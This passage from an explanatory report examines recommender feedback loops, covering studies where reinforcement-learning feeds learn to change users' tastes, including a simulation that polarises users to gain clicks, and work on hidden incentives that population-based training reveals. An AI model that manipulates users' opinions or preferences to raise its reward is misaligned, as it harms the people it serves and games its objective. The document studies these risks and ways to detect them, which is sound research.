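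We can't tell from the experiments on real feeds how large this effect is. Hardt's assumption may be reasonable for a listener's long-standing taste in music and much less reasonable for someone's interest in a topic they first came across in the feed.

Even a stable signal isn't necessarily good for users. In Hardt's equation, f* is the part of the response that doesn't depend on the prediction. If alarming headlines attract clicks wherever they appear, their appeal is part of f*, and retraining will favour them. The result supports the claim that a feed can recover from its own early errors, but not that retraining will lead it to show what people would choose on reflection.

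### Populations that respond slowly

The distribution D(θ) depends only on the current model, which assumes that people react immediately and that earlier versions no longer affect them. In practice, earlier versions can have lasting effects, such as on whom people follow on X. Farina and Perdomo make the same point about music services, where what people listen to depends on the whole history of recommended playlists.

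*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) studies a setting where each round's data depend on both the new model and the previous round's data. In one version, a fixed share of the population adjusts to the new model each round. In a second version, one group reacts to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on.

Memory makes retraining less stable. In the simplest example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + ε × (current outcome) + ε × (new prediction), and each new model predicts the latest outcome. Each prediction is therefore 1 + 2ε × (previous prediction). With ε = 0.4, the predictions settle at 5, but with ε = 0.6 they grow without limit. The original theorem, which ignores memory, would allow any ε below 1. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε < 1/(1 + s/c), where s and c are the smoothness and strong-convexity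 constants of the loss. In this example, that means ε < 0.5.

A platform could instead wait for people to adjust before each retraining. Brown and colleagues tried this in a simulation built from 18,357 real credit records, in which three groups of loan applicants reacted at different speeds. Waiting meant fewer retrainings in the two settings where applicants reacted less strongly, but it took longer overall. In those settings, accuracy was high long before the model stopped changing, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a feedback loop has settled.

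Slow reactions also make it harder to find the best model. Brown and colleagues judge a model by its long-run loss, meaning its loss once people have fully adjusted to it. They prove that stable and optimal models are within 2Lε/(c(1 − ε)) of each other, a looser bound than the one without memory. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) extended their two-term method to this setting in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*. The extended method seeks the model with the lowest long-run loss instead of a stable one.

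These guarantees hold only if people respond to each model according to a fixed rule, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a platform has no clear way to verify that they do. To measure long-run loss directly, a platform would have to leave a model unchanged until its users had adjusted. There is little time for that when models change every minute and A/B tests last a week.

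## When the system is trained to plan ahead for each user

Ordinary retraining fits a model to existing data without accounting for how the new model will change users. Reinforcement learning over a long episode accounts for some of that change, because it credits each recommendation with what the same user does afterwards. A recommender trained this way can therefore raise its reward by changing the user.

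### How a detour can pay

Engineers usually model this kind of recommendation as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, rewards, a discount factor γ and a transition function. The transition function T(s′|s, a) is the probability that showing item a to a user in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. Many training methods estimate Q(s, a), the average discounted sum of rewards after showing item a in state s and then following the policy.

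Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the items a feed normally shows. The feed could instead start with five unappealing items. The user has only a 10% chance of clicking on each, but seeing them changes the user's tastes, so that they click on 60% of what comes next. Over N recommendations, the normal feed gets 0.3N clicks on average, and the alternative gets 0.5 + 0.6(N − 5) if N is at least 5.

| Recommendations counted | Clicks without the detour | Clicks with the detour |
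|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 15.5 |

The detour loses one click in total, and each later recommendation gains 0.3 of a click, so the detour yields more clicks overall once the horizon reaches nine recommendations. If the horizon is unlimited and later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per recommendation, the detour is better when γ is above about 0.83. The reward counts only clicks in every case, and the system changes the user's tastes when doing so is part of the sequence that collects the most clicks.

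### Why companies plan ahead, and what they gain

Companies have good reason to optimise for more than the next click, since a feed that maximises clicks will favour misleading titles. Around 2011 and 2012, YouTube switched its main targets from click-through rate to watch time and session length. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), the switch coincided with YouTube's efforts to make its advertising model work at scale.

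YouTube later used reinforcement learning in one of the models that pick candidate videos. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe how the model credited each video with the user's activity over the next 4 to 10 hours. For each recommendation in the log, the basic method moves the policy π in the direction

(π(a|s) / β(a|s)) × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

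where R is the total reward over those hours and β(a|s) is the estimated probability that the systems that produced the log would have shown video a. A video that came before a long evening of viewing becomes more likely to appear. The ratio corrects for older systems' choices, much as inverse-propensity weighting does.

Viewing time rose by 0.85% when the engineers adapted this correction to pages that show several videos, and by 0.07% when they added exploration. But the old and new versions used the same reward, so these gains come from better use of data and don't measure the value of planning further ahead.

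Spotify tested the horizon itself. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compared a system that recommends the podcast a listener is most likely to try with one that uses the score

P(listener tries it) × (1 + expected number of days they return to it in the next 59)

A podcast that 5% of listeners try and then return to on nine days scores 0.5, so it ranks above one that 10% try and then return to on two days, which scores 0.3.

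In the first test, each user got one recommendation, and the methods gave different recommendations for 63% of users. For those users, the long-term method led to fewer first plays, but over 60 days people spent 81% more minutes on the recommended podcast and listened to it on 32% more days. A second test changed a row of recommendations for nine weeks. Total podcast listening was 1.7% higher by the eighth week, and 5.4% more users made a lasting discovery. The gains took weeks to appear, so a short A/B test would have missed much of them.

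More recent systems plan ahead in different ways. *RecoMind* (2025) compares a policy trained on whole sessions with a greedy one, in a test on 40 million users of a video service. Kuaishou trained a recommender on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator (*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, 2025). Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, has trained one model on whether users return to Pins they saved (*Save, Revisit, Retain*, 2025) and others on what users do later in a session (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, 2026).

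| System | What earns a recommendation credit | Gain in a live test |
|---|---|---|
| *RecoMind* | Activity in the rest of the session | Videos watched +8.85%; watches of at least 10 seconds +15.81% |
| Kuaishou short videos | Long-run value of the viewer's relationship with the creator | Watch time +0.131%; weekly retention +0.021% |
| Pinterest, saved Pins | Return visits to saved Pins | Clicks on revisited Pins +0.95% to +1.42% |
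| Pinterest, home feed | Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session | Sessions with a meaningful action +0.36%; weekly users about +0.1% |

Pinterest would ideally reward a recommendation whenever the user came back, but Wang and colleagues explain that returns are too rare and too late for this, and that it's hard to tell which recommendation caused them. They therefore looked for earlier signs among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the past two weeks. About 4% of these people then became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers studied what they had done before the switch. Saving Pins and following chains of related Pins were associated with a higher chance of switching, while skimming many topics was associated with a lower chance after adjusting for how much each person had seen. These are only correlations, since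 keen users may both save more and return more, but the live tests suggest that rewarding such behaviour does bring people back slightly more often.

The model learns to predict a user's later behaviour by supervised learning. A company can therefore train a recommender to look ahead without using reinforcement learning, and we can't tell whether a model's training is myopic just from knowing that it is supervised.

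Pinterest also tried doubling the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with a Pin outside their known interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more "use cases" rose by 0.18%. Engineers trained the recommender to broaden people's interests because they believed this would keep people on the service. Most users would probably welcome this, but it shows that a commercial system can already be trained to influence people's tastes in order to retain them.

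### Opinions on the path to reward

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define user tampering as a recommender's manipulation of a user's opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. They study it with causal influence diagrams, in which squares represent decisions, diamonds represent rewards and circles represent all other variables. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dashed arrows show the information available to the system when it makes a decision.

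A simple diagram of a recommender would contain only its recommendations, its records of the user and its rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students, Alice and Bob, to show what this leaves out. Both have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, so the system has identical records of them. But Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. An article on national politics is more likely to get a click from Alice. The diagram therefore needs another circle for the interests and opinions that the records don't capture. Recommendations can change these opinions, and opinions affect later clicks, which creates the path

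recommendation → hidden opinions → later record → later reward

A system has an instrumental control incentive on any circle in the diagram that lies on a path from one of its decisions to one of its rewards. The hidden opinions lie on such a path, so influencing them could affect the reward but would not necessarily raise it. If the system could raise its expected reward by changing those opinions, it also has an instrumental goal, meaning an outcome that helps it get reward.

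Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions at some point. They say a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. In the nine-recommendation example, training in that other world would never favour the five unappealing items, so a feed that shows them is exploiting user tampering.

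The second definition also covers a lot of harmless influence. A music service that spaces out a favourite song so that listeners don't tire of it would meet the definition, because the spacing would be pointless if listening couldn't change tastes. The definition identifies influence that training has favoured, but we need another standard to decide whether that influence is bad.

Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as tampering with the transition function, because changing a user's opinions changes the chance of a click but not the reward for one. User tampering resembles reward tampering, in which a system alters its own reward function so that the same outcomes score higher.

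Several proposed solutions to reward tampering don't work for recommenders. They require that the hidden quantity the system might alter doesn't affect what the system observes next. In a recommender, that quantity is the user's opinions, which affect the clicks the system observes, and the system needs a record of users' responses to learn. Another solution would reward the system for the clicks that a fixed model of the user predicts. This could work in principle, but someone who became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommendations would keep getting a feed built for their old interests. Other researchers have proposed penalizing shifts in users' preferences, or using path-specific objectives, which exclude reward gained in certain ways.

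### A simulated feed that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper by simulating a feed that makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Users differ in how likely they are to click on each type of source.

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
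| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever the feed shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, it multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 75%. Left-wing articles have the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing articles, while centrists' chances don't change.

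The recommender's only inputs are how often it has shown each source and how many clicks each has received. It gets a reward of 1 per click, with γ = 0.999, and uses Q-learning, which corrects its estimates of Q after each response. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided the deep neural networks common in industry because simple Q-learning provably converges to the best policy, while a deep network might settle on a good policy that doesn't involve tampering.

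The learned policy has three overlapping phases for left-wing users. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly shows centrist and left-wing articles, which reveal the user's side. In the second quarter, it mostly shows right-wing articles, even though these users rarely click on them. In the second half, it mainly shows left-wing articles, which the users are now more likely to click on. For right-wing users, the policy does the same with left and right swapped, and centrists mostly get the content they already preferred. The policy treated four new kinds of user the same way, including some with more extreme preferences than any in training.

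The algorithm can discover this strategy gradually because each opposing article has an immediate effect. If the factor is 1.1, showing the strong-left user one right-wing article at the start loses 0.3 clicks but raises their click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 44% for the other 29 recommendations. That gains up to 1.2 clicks, so even one opposing article increases total clicks.

This matters for real systems because Spotify's method scores each recommendation as if the existing system will make all the later ones. YouTube's method is similar because its reward comes from hours in which older systems chose the other videos. Systems trained in these ways could learn a gradual detour over several retrainings, but they probably wouldn't learn one in which the user's tastes change only after all five unappealing items.

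In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) partly remove this limit for music recommendations by correcting for several later choices at once. They also let the system simulate a listener's future responses before it picks a track. They tested both ideas only on recorded data.

### Was the result built in?

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarisation effect into their simulation themselves, which is an obvious objection to it. They reply that they wanted to find out whether an algorithm would exploit a means of influence if it had one, and that the effect is a simplified version of a real one, since research has found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They acknowledge that the simulation is less informative about how tampering would look in practice.

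This is a good reply to the charge that the result is trivial. The designers supplied the effect, but the algorithm learned how to identify a user's side, when to show opposing articles and when to stop. But whether that strategy works depends on how quickly people change, which the designers also chose. In the simulation, a strong-left user's click rate can nearly double within 30 recommendations, whereas seven weeks on X's algorithm shifted real people's political attitudes by about 0.12 standard deviations. The simulation also models changes only in what people click on. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but someone can click on more left-wing articles without changing their mind.

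They also compared the learned policy with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the source that has the best click rate. The alternative earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training kept converging on tampering even though a safer policy was almost as good. But it also means tampering gained little here. The alternative also influences users, since its ten random recommendations include about three opposing articles for each left-wing or right-wing user.

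Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built a follow-up simulation with richer assumptions. Users move towards content close to their own beliefs, move away from content far from them, and can leave if dissatisfied. When the feed recommended content at random, users started to leave after about 30 recommendations, and all had left by about 80.

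The risk of losing users can make a detour much less attractive. In the 30-recommendation version of the earlier example, suppose each of the five unappealing items has a 10% chance of driving the user away. The detour then yields about 9.3 clicks instead of 15.5, barely more than the 9 from the normal feed.

Sparr also tested a simple algorithm that doesn't plan ahead. It samples the seven political categories for 25 recommendations and then keeps showing whichever has the best click rate. Nearly all users stayed for 500 recommendations, but their beliefs clustered in seven narrow bands. A feed can therefore narrow people's beliefs without planning ahead, so narrower beliefs on a real platform wouldn't be evidence of user tampering.

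### Which preferences should the system serve?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask how to judge a system that changes the preferences people use to judge it. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for a step, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on θ, so the same event can be good under one set of preferences and bad under another. The system's actions can also change θ, through the transition function T(s′, θ′|s, θ, a).

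In one example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. A system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement counts Bob's rating at each step, so three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = +100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

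Carroll and colleagues call this case normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by both sets of Bob's preferences. They point out that the same numbers with a different story can make the influence seem desirable, though we may feel sure in this case that the first set should count. We therefore can't determine from the mathematics alone whether Bob has been manipulated or educated.

They also prove a general version of the detour result. Suppose a person has two possible cognitive states, the system can switch them permanently from the first to the second, and nothing happens by chance. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best average the system could get without it, then for any sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences the person. This is true however much reward the system loses while making the switch, because the higher average eventually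 makes up for the loss.

A longer horizon is sometimes safer. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets a good immediate response but leaves the user disillusioned, so a system with a one-step horizon always chooses it and one with a longer horizon doesn't. They note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon lets the system account for the delayed drawbacks of some kinds of influence, but it also makes other kinds possible or worthwhile.

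They then compare eight objectives a designer might choose:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objections to being changed |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or leave the person unhappy later |
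| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Can still favour bad influence, and gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no change to how their preferences would have developed | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the current step only | Still allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
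| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | May rule out everything except inaction |

ParetoUD, one of their own proposals, allows a policy only if all of these possible selves would rate it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where switching to another can't make one self better off without making a different self worse off. In Bob's case, only leaving him alone passes.

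Initial reward can fail, though it may look safe because it ignores later preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps pushing even after finding that he now hates it, because the original Derek would have approved.

Each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows how a person's preferences work and change, and argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with full knowledge. That seems right about whose judgement should count. In practice, though, objectives that compare a person with how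 they would have been without the system are even harder to apply, because a platform can't observe this for someone who has used it for years.

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People usually help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which version of a person to serve, and an AI system might do the same.

### Would we notice it on a real platform?

None of the company tests described here shows a deployed recommender changing users' tastes to make them easier to please, but the tests weren't designed to detect this. They measure engagement, which would rise if the recommender found better items, arranged them in a better order or changed what people wanted. *RecoMind*'s gain of 8.85% in videos watched could include all three effects.

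Short horizons encourage clickbait, the best-documented problem. The sleep-reminder campaign is evidence that a recommender can raise use for weeks by learning from users' reactions, without any sign of planning. Luo and colleagues suggest that platforms could deliberately design such campaigns to discover preferences their systems have missed. This exploration would still aim to find existing tastes.

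Slow manipulation is also hard to learn in practice. Maystre and colleagues found that one recommendation is such a small part of 60 days of listening that its effect is hard to separate from noise. They got around this by tracking a listener's relationship with each podcast, so they planned for habits without modelling changes in general taste. Many other systems plan only a few hours ahead or to the end of a session. Matveev and colleagues point out that OneRec learns to match a reward model and doesn't optimise long-term reward. But a short horizon offers little protection if tastes change quickly, since a viewer of short videos can get through nine recommendations in a few minutes.

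A platform could look for tampering by recording when its planning model passes over an item with a much better predicted response in favour of one the user will probably ignore. It could randomly replace some of those choices with the item the model passed over, then later ask users in both groups to choose from a menu the recommender hadn't arranged. If the planner's choices changed what people picked and also raised their later engagement, that would match the pattern Kasirzadeh and Evans describe. The platform would still have to decide whether the change was bad for its users.

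## How short-sighted training can still reward effects on later data

Training over long episodes can reward a recommender for changing its users. Short-sighted training should not give this reward. However, platforms also choose between models, and by the time they compare the models, each one may have changed the data that determine its score.

### Accident, selection and aim

A cross-episode objective is an aim that affects results in later episodes when a model pursues it, although nobody intended the training signal to reward that. Behaviour that helps later episodes doesn't by itself show that a model has one. For example, the invented news feed became more accurate when 375 general readers left, but it drove them away by accident, after ten unlucky trials.

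Suppose a company runs 20 copies of that feed, each with its own readers, and every month replaces the four least accurate copies with duplicates of the four most accurate. A feed that has lost its general readers gets 82% of its predictions right instead of 70%, so the company duplicates it, along with whatever made it show so much sport. The procedure therefore selects for feeds that drive general readers away, even though each copy only predicts the next click and its calculations need not include next month's audience.

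A model has a cross-episode objective only if it chooses its outputs because of the effect it expects them to have later. We could distinguish this from accidental or selected behaviour by removing the later benefit. Accidental behaviour would continue, and selected behaviour would continue until further training or selection removed it. A model that aimed at the benefit would stop once it learned that the benefit was gone.

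*How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes several meanings of "myopic". A model can be short-sighted in what its predictions take into account or in what it optimizes for. Its training can also be blind to consequences, when the model's outputs have no effect on the training data. The outputs of a recommender that learns online do affect its later training data, so its training is not blind to consequences, however short-sighted its loss function is.

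### Incentives that a learner doesn't act on

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for some behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if it wouldn't. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

The news feed has an incentive to drive general readers away, because fans are easier to predict. Myopic training on single clicks hides this incentive from the learner. Comparing 20 feeds by accuracy may reveal it, but the feeds still might not learn to drive readers away, perhaps because it's too hard to work out which articles make people leave. The engineers may not know about the incentive either, so they could unknowingly reveal it to the learner by changing how they train, even if they leave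 the loss unchanged.

Krueger and colleagues usually prefer hiding an incentive to change people's tastes over rewarding a system for keeping those tastes fixed.

If a learner doesn't pursue an incentive, we can't easily tell whether the incentive is hidden or the learner is too weak to pursue it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

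### A prediction task with a useful mistake

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers at each step. Both come from normal distributions with a mean of 0. The second number always has a variance of 1, while the first has a variance of σ² in one state of the environment and 0 in the other. The loss is squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have a variance of 0 at the next step.

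Predicting p for the second number gives an expected loss of 1 + p². Compared with predicting 0, a prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the current loss and reduces the loss at the next step by σ². A learner that always predicts 0 has an average loss of 1 + σ² per step, and one that always predicts just above 0.5 has a loss of about 1.25. The deliberate mistake lowers the average loss if σ² is more than 0.25.

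Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. The slope of the expected loss with respect to p is 2p, so descent always moves the prediction towards 0. The slope has no term for the next step, because gradient training leaves out the model's effect on its data.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT) as an outer loop. PBT trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps (the interval, T), it ranks the learners and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Most tuning methods choose only settings, but PBT also copies the learned parameters, so it can directly favour parameters that shift the data.

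With PBT and a large population, learners often failed the test by predicting more than 0.5. The loss function was unchanged, and PBT ranked the learners only by their loss at the last step of each interval.

### A game against one's past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
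|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and 1 less in the next, so a learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The learner is meant to be myopic (γ = 0), so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating fails the test because it gives up reward now for a better situation later.

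The policy is a single number that sets the probability of cooperating, which we can call q. If q′ was the probability in the previous round, the expected reward is

−0.5 − 0.5q + q′

Myopic gradient training holds the previous move fixed, so raising q by 0.1 appears to lower the expected reward by 0.05. But a learner that has kept the same policy for a while has q′ = q, and its expected reward is −0.5 + 0.5q. Among such learners, one that cooperates more, with q higher by 0.1, therefore gets 0.05 more expected reward, which is as large as the decrease that the gradient implies.

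Learners without an outer loop almost always passed the test, while those with PBT often failed. Failures were more common in larger populations, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, because a large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners for PBT to copy. Shorter intervals also led to more cooperation, because they let the outer loop act more often between steps of ordinary training.

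The effect of shorter intervals is surprising if we think of the outer loop as simply looking further ahead, because learners cooperated even with T = 1, when PBT compared them on one round. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that always cooperate and get 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so PBT copies it over another learner. In the next round, the copy gets 0.5 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector gets −0.5 and comes last.

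In this example, both defectors soon get −0.5 in every round, and PBT replaces them one after the other with cooperators. Defecting benefits each learner only once. After that, its earlier defection lowers its score, which PBT uses to decide which learners to replace.

Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that used gradients to raise total reward over the interval. Learners cooperated only when T, the length of the interval, was more than 1. An outer loop can therefore reveal the incentive either by adding up rewards over a longer period or by detecting the correlation between a learner's current and past actions.

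### Short-sighted averages

Q-learning can pick up that correlation without an outer loop. With γ = 0, it estimates the value of each move as the average reward that came with it. In this test, it chose the move with the higher estimate 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. It had no record of its previous move. If cooperation and defection had been equally common in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the learner would settle on defecting.

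A learner that mostly cooperates gets different averages, because it usually cooperates right after cooperating, which earns 0. When it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 the first time, which raises its estimate for defecting, so it may defect again. Each repeated defection earns −0.5, which lowers that estimate until it falls below the one for cooperating and the learner switches back. In the runs that failed, both estimates stayed near −0.07 and the learner cooperated 80% to 90% of the time.

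This happened in three of the first five runs and 10 of all 30. It persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they haven't proved that it never ends. It depended on a special start, in which the learner had one invented memory of a bad result from defecting, and its previous move counted as cooperation. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

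The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often Q-learning fails, but it shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. It also matters that the learner doesn't observe its previous move, because if it did, it would learn that defecting earns 0.5 more in both rows of the table.

### Does training optimise across episodes?

Researchers disagreed in 2019 about which algorithms should count as short-sighted. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) discussed how to train a system that answers questions without trying to influence later ones. In the comments, a reader called Ofer described an algorithm that replaces all of a model's parameters with random ones after any episode in which the model fails to reach its goal, and otherwise leaves the model unchanged.

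This algorithm evaluates a model only on the current episode, but it favours models that make later episodes easier. Suppose one model succeeds 90% of the time and has no effect on later episodes. It will survive nine episodes on average. Another model has only an 80% chance of succeeding in its first episode, but if it does, it changes its surroundings so that it succeeds 99% of the time from then on. It will survive 80 episodes on average. If the algorithm is equally likely to draw either model, it will use the second for far more episodes.

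Wei Dai replied that gradient descent shouldn't behave this way, because the gradient for one episode leads away from parameters that do worse in that episode, even if they improve later ones. Ofer agreed and limited the argument to evolutionary algorithms, which keep or discard whole models. Krueger and colleagues' main results fit this distinction, since plain gradient training passed both tests, while PBT, which is partly evolutionary, often failed them.

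Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected to calling Ofer's algorithm episodic, since it optimises total performance and in effect ignores where episodes end. Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell without simulating the algorithm. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether training would be more likely to produce a policy with some worrying property than one without it. Ofer's algorithm is clearly more likely to produce policies that raise reward in later episodes, because only such policies last. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism that would make ordinary reinforcement learning favour them.

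Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising reward within an episode. The Q-learning result shows how much this depends on the conditions. Q-learning's convergence proof assumes that the learner observes the full state. The learner didn't in Krueger and colleagues' test, and no recommender observes the full state of its users.

Christiano's question is still the most useful part of the exchange for judging a real platform, because it applies to everything that decides which model is kept. If a company trains its ranking model by gradient descent on single clicks but then chooses between models by how their users behave a month later, the answer can still be yes.

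### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They start each learner in its own copy of the environment and move every learner to the next copy after each step. If there are more copies than steps in the interval, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop compares the learners. A learner that cooperates still loses 0.5, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive, which is a competitor.

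This worked in both unit tests, where the unwanted behaviour fell to nearly the level seen in training without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners with T = 1, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this, but frequent copying may fill a small group with near-identical learners, so a cooperator often arrives just after another cooperator and gets the benefit anyway.

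### The simulated news feed

The news feed that Krueger and colleagues simulated is closer to a recommender, though they call it an extremely crude picture of reality. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the system puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. Users of that type then become more or less likely to return, depending on their interest in the top article, and always become more interested in its topic.

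The recommender was a small neural network that learned by gradient descent to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, and compared ordinary training with population-based training (PBT), which copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. PBT did not tune hyperparameters here, so any difference came from the copying.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and the users' interests both shifted faster, and interests shifted further overall. In most runs, the audience consisted of a single type of user within a few hundred steps. These results held as long as the user types were about equally common at the start and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

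A more accurate recommender shifts users faster in this simulation because it more often shows them what they like, which brings them back, so faster shifts alone don't prove that PBT selected for them. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared learners at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, PBT caused less shift than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

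That interpretation is reasonable, but accuracy is a poor variable to hold constant because a shift can raise it. An audience with one type of user is easier to predict, so some learners may have passed 60% accuracy only because their audience had already narrowed. The unit tests are better evidence that selection can reward influence. The simulated feed shows that the same training method is associated with larger shifts in a setting where designers would care about them.

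Context swapping failed in the news feed. It made no clear difference to the size or speed of the shifts under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning worse. All 20 copies began with the same users but diverged over time, so a learner that moved to another copy had to serve users with different tastes. Swapping works only if the copies stay similar enough for one policy to suit them all. They did in the unit tests, but they soon become too different when a recommender changes its users.

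### Test groups that share their data

A platform's A/B tests and launch decisions resemble population-based training (PBT) in that they compare whole models and give the winner more users. But most companies run these tests in a way that accidentally works somewhat like context swapping. The versions usually learn from one shared log, so if one version gives up short-term performance to collect useful data, its competitors also benefit.

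*A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) shows how sharing data affects exploration. In its simulation, several algorithms chose among 11 items with click rates between 5% and 15%. When the algorithms shared data, greedy ones did very well and ε-greedy, which sometimes picks at random, came last. When each learned only from its own data, ε-greedy rose to second place. Jeunen argues that sharing data is widespread in industry because it's simpler to manage and gives every model more to learn from.

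Exploration has the same structure as cooperation in the unit test, since it reduces clicks now and improves later choices. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) describe exploration under data sharing as a "tragedy of the commons". They prove that a greedy algorithm's total regret grows in proportion to time when it runs alone, but stays below a fixed limit when it shares data with an algorithm that explores. A test comparing the two on shared data can therefore pick the greedy algorithm even if the platform would do worse by giving it to everyone. Sharing data thus weakens selection for useful effects on later data as well as harmful ones.

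Google has seen data leak between test groups on a live recommender. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which some countries got a version that promoted recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old version, those with tastes closest to the treated countries also began to watch more new content. The researchers attribute this to the shared training data, but acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison of countries can't fully establish it.

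Engineers want to remove this leak because it biases their results. Brennan and colleagues compare designs that train each version only on its own users' data, keep similar users together, or split the items as well as the users. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the pooled data but weights each example by how likely it was to come from each group. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) splits both users and items to measure a version's effect on the stock of content people discover.

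Brennan and colleagues say that a good test should measure the feedback loop within each algorithm and suppress only the loops between algorithms. That is the right goal for predicting what will happen after a launch. But a test that accurately measures an algorithm's own loop also rewards every way that loop can raise the algorithm's score, including by changing people. Better experiments could therefore reveal an incentive that less careful ones hid.

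### Users stay with the version that changed them

Sharing a log between versions does little to hide the incentive to change users themselves. In most A/B tests, each user gets the same version throughout, so if that version changes their tastes or habits, their later clicks count towards its score. Full context swapping would also have to move users between versions.

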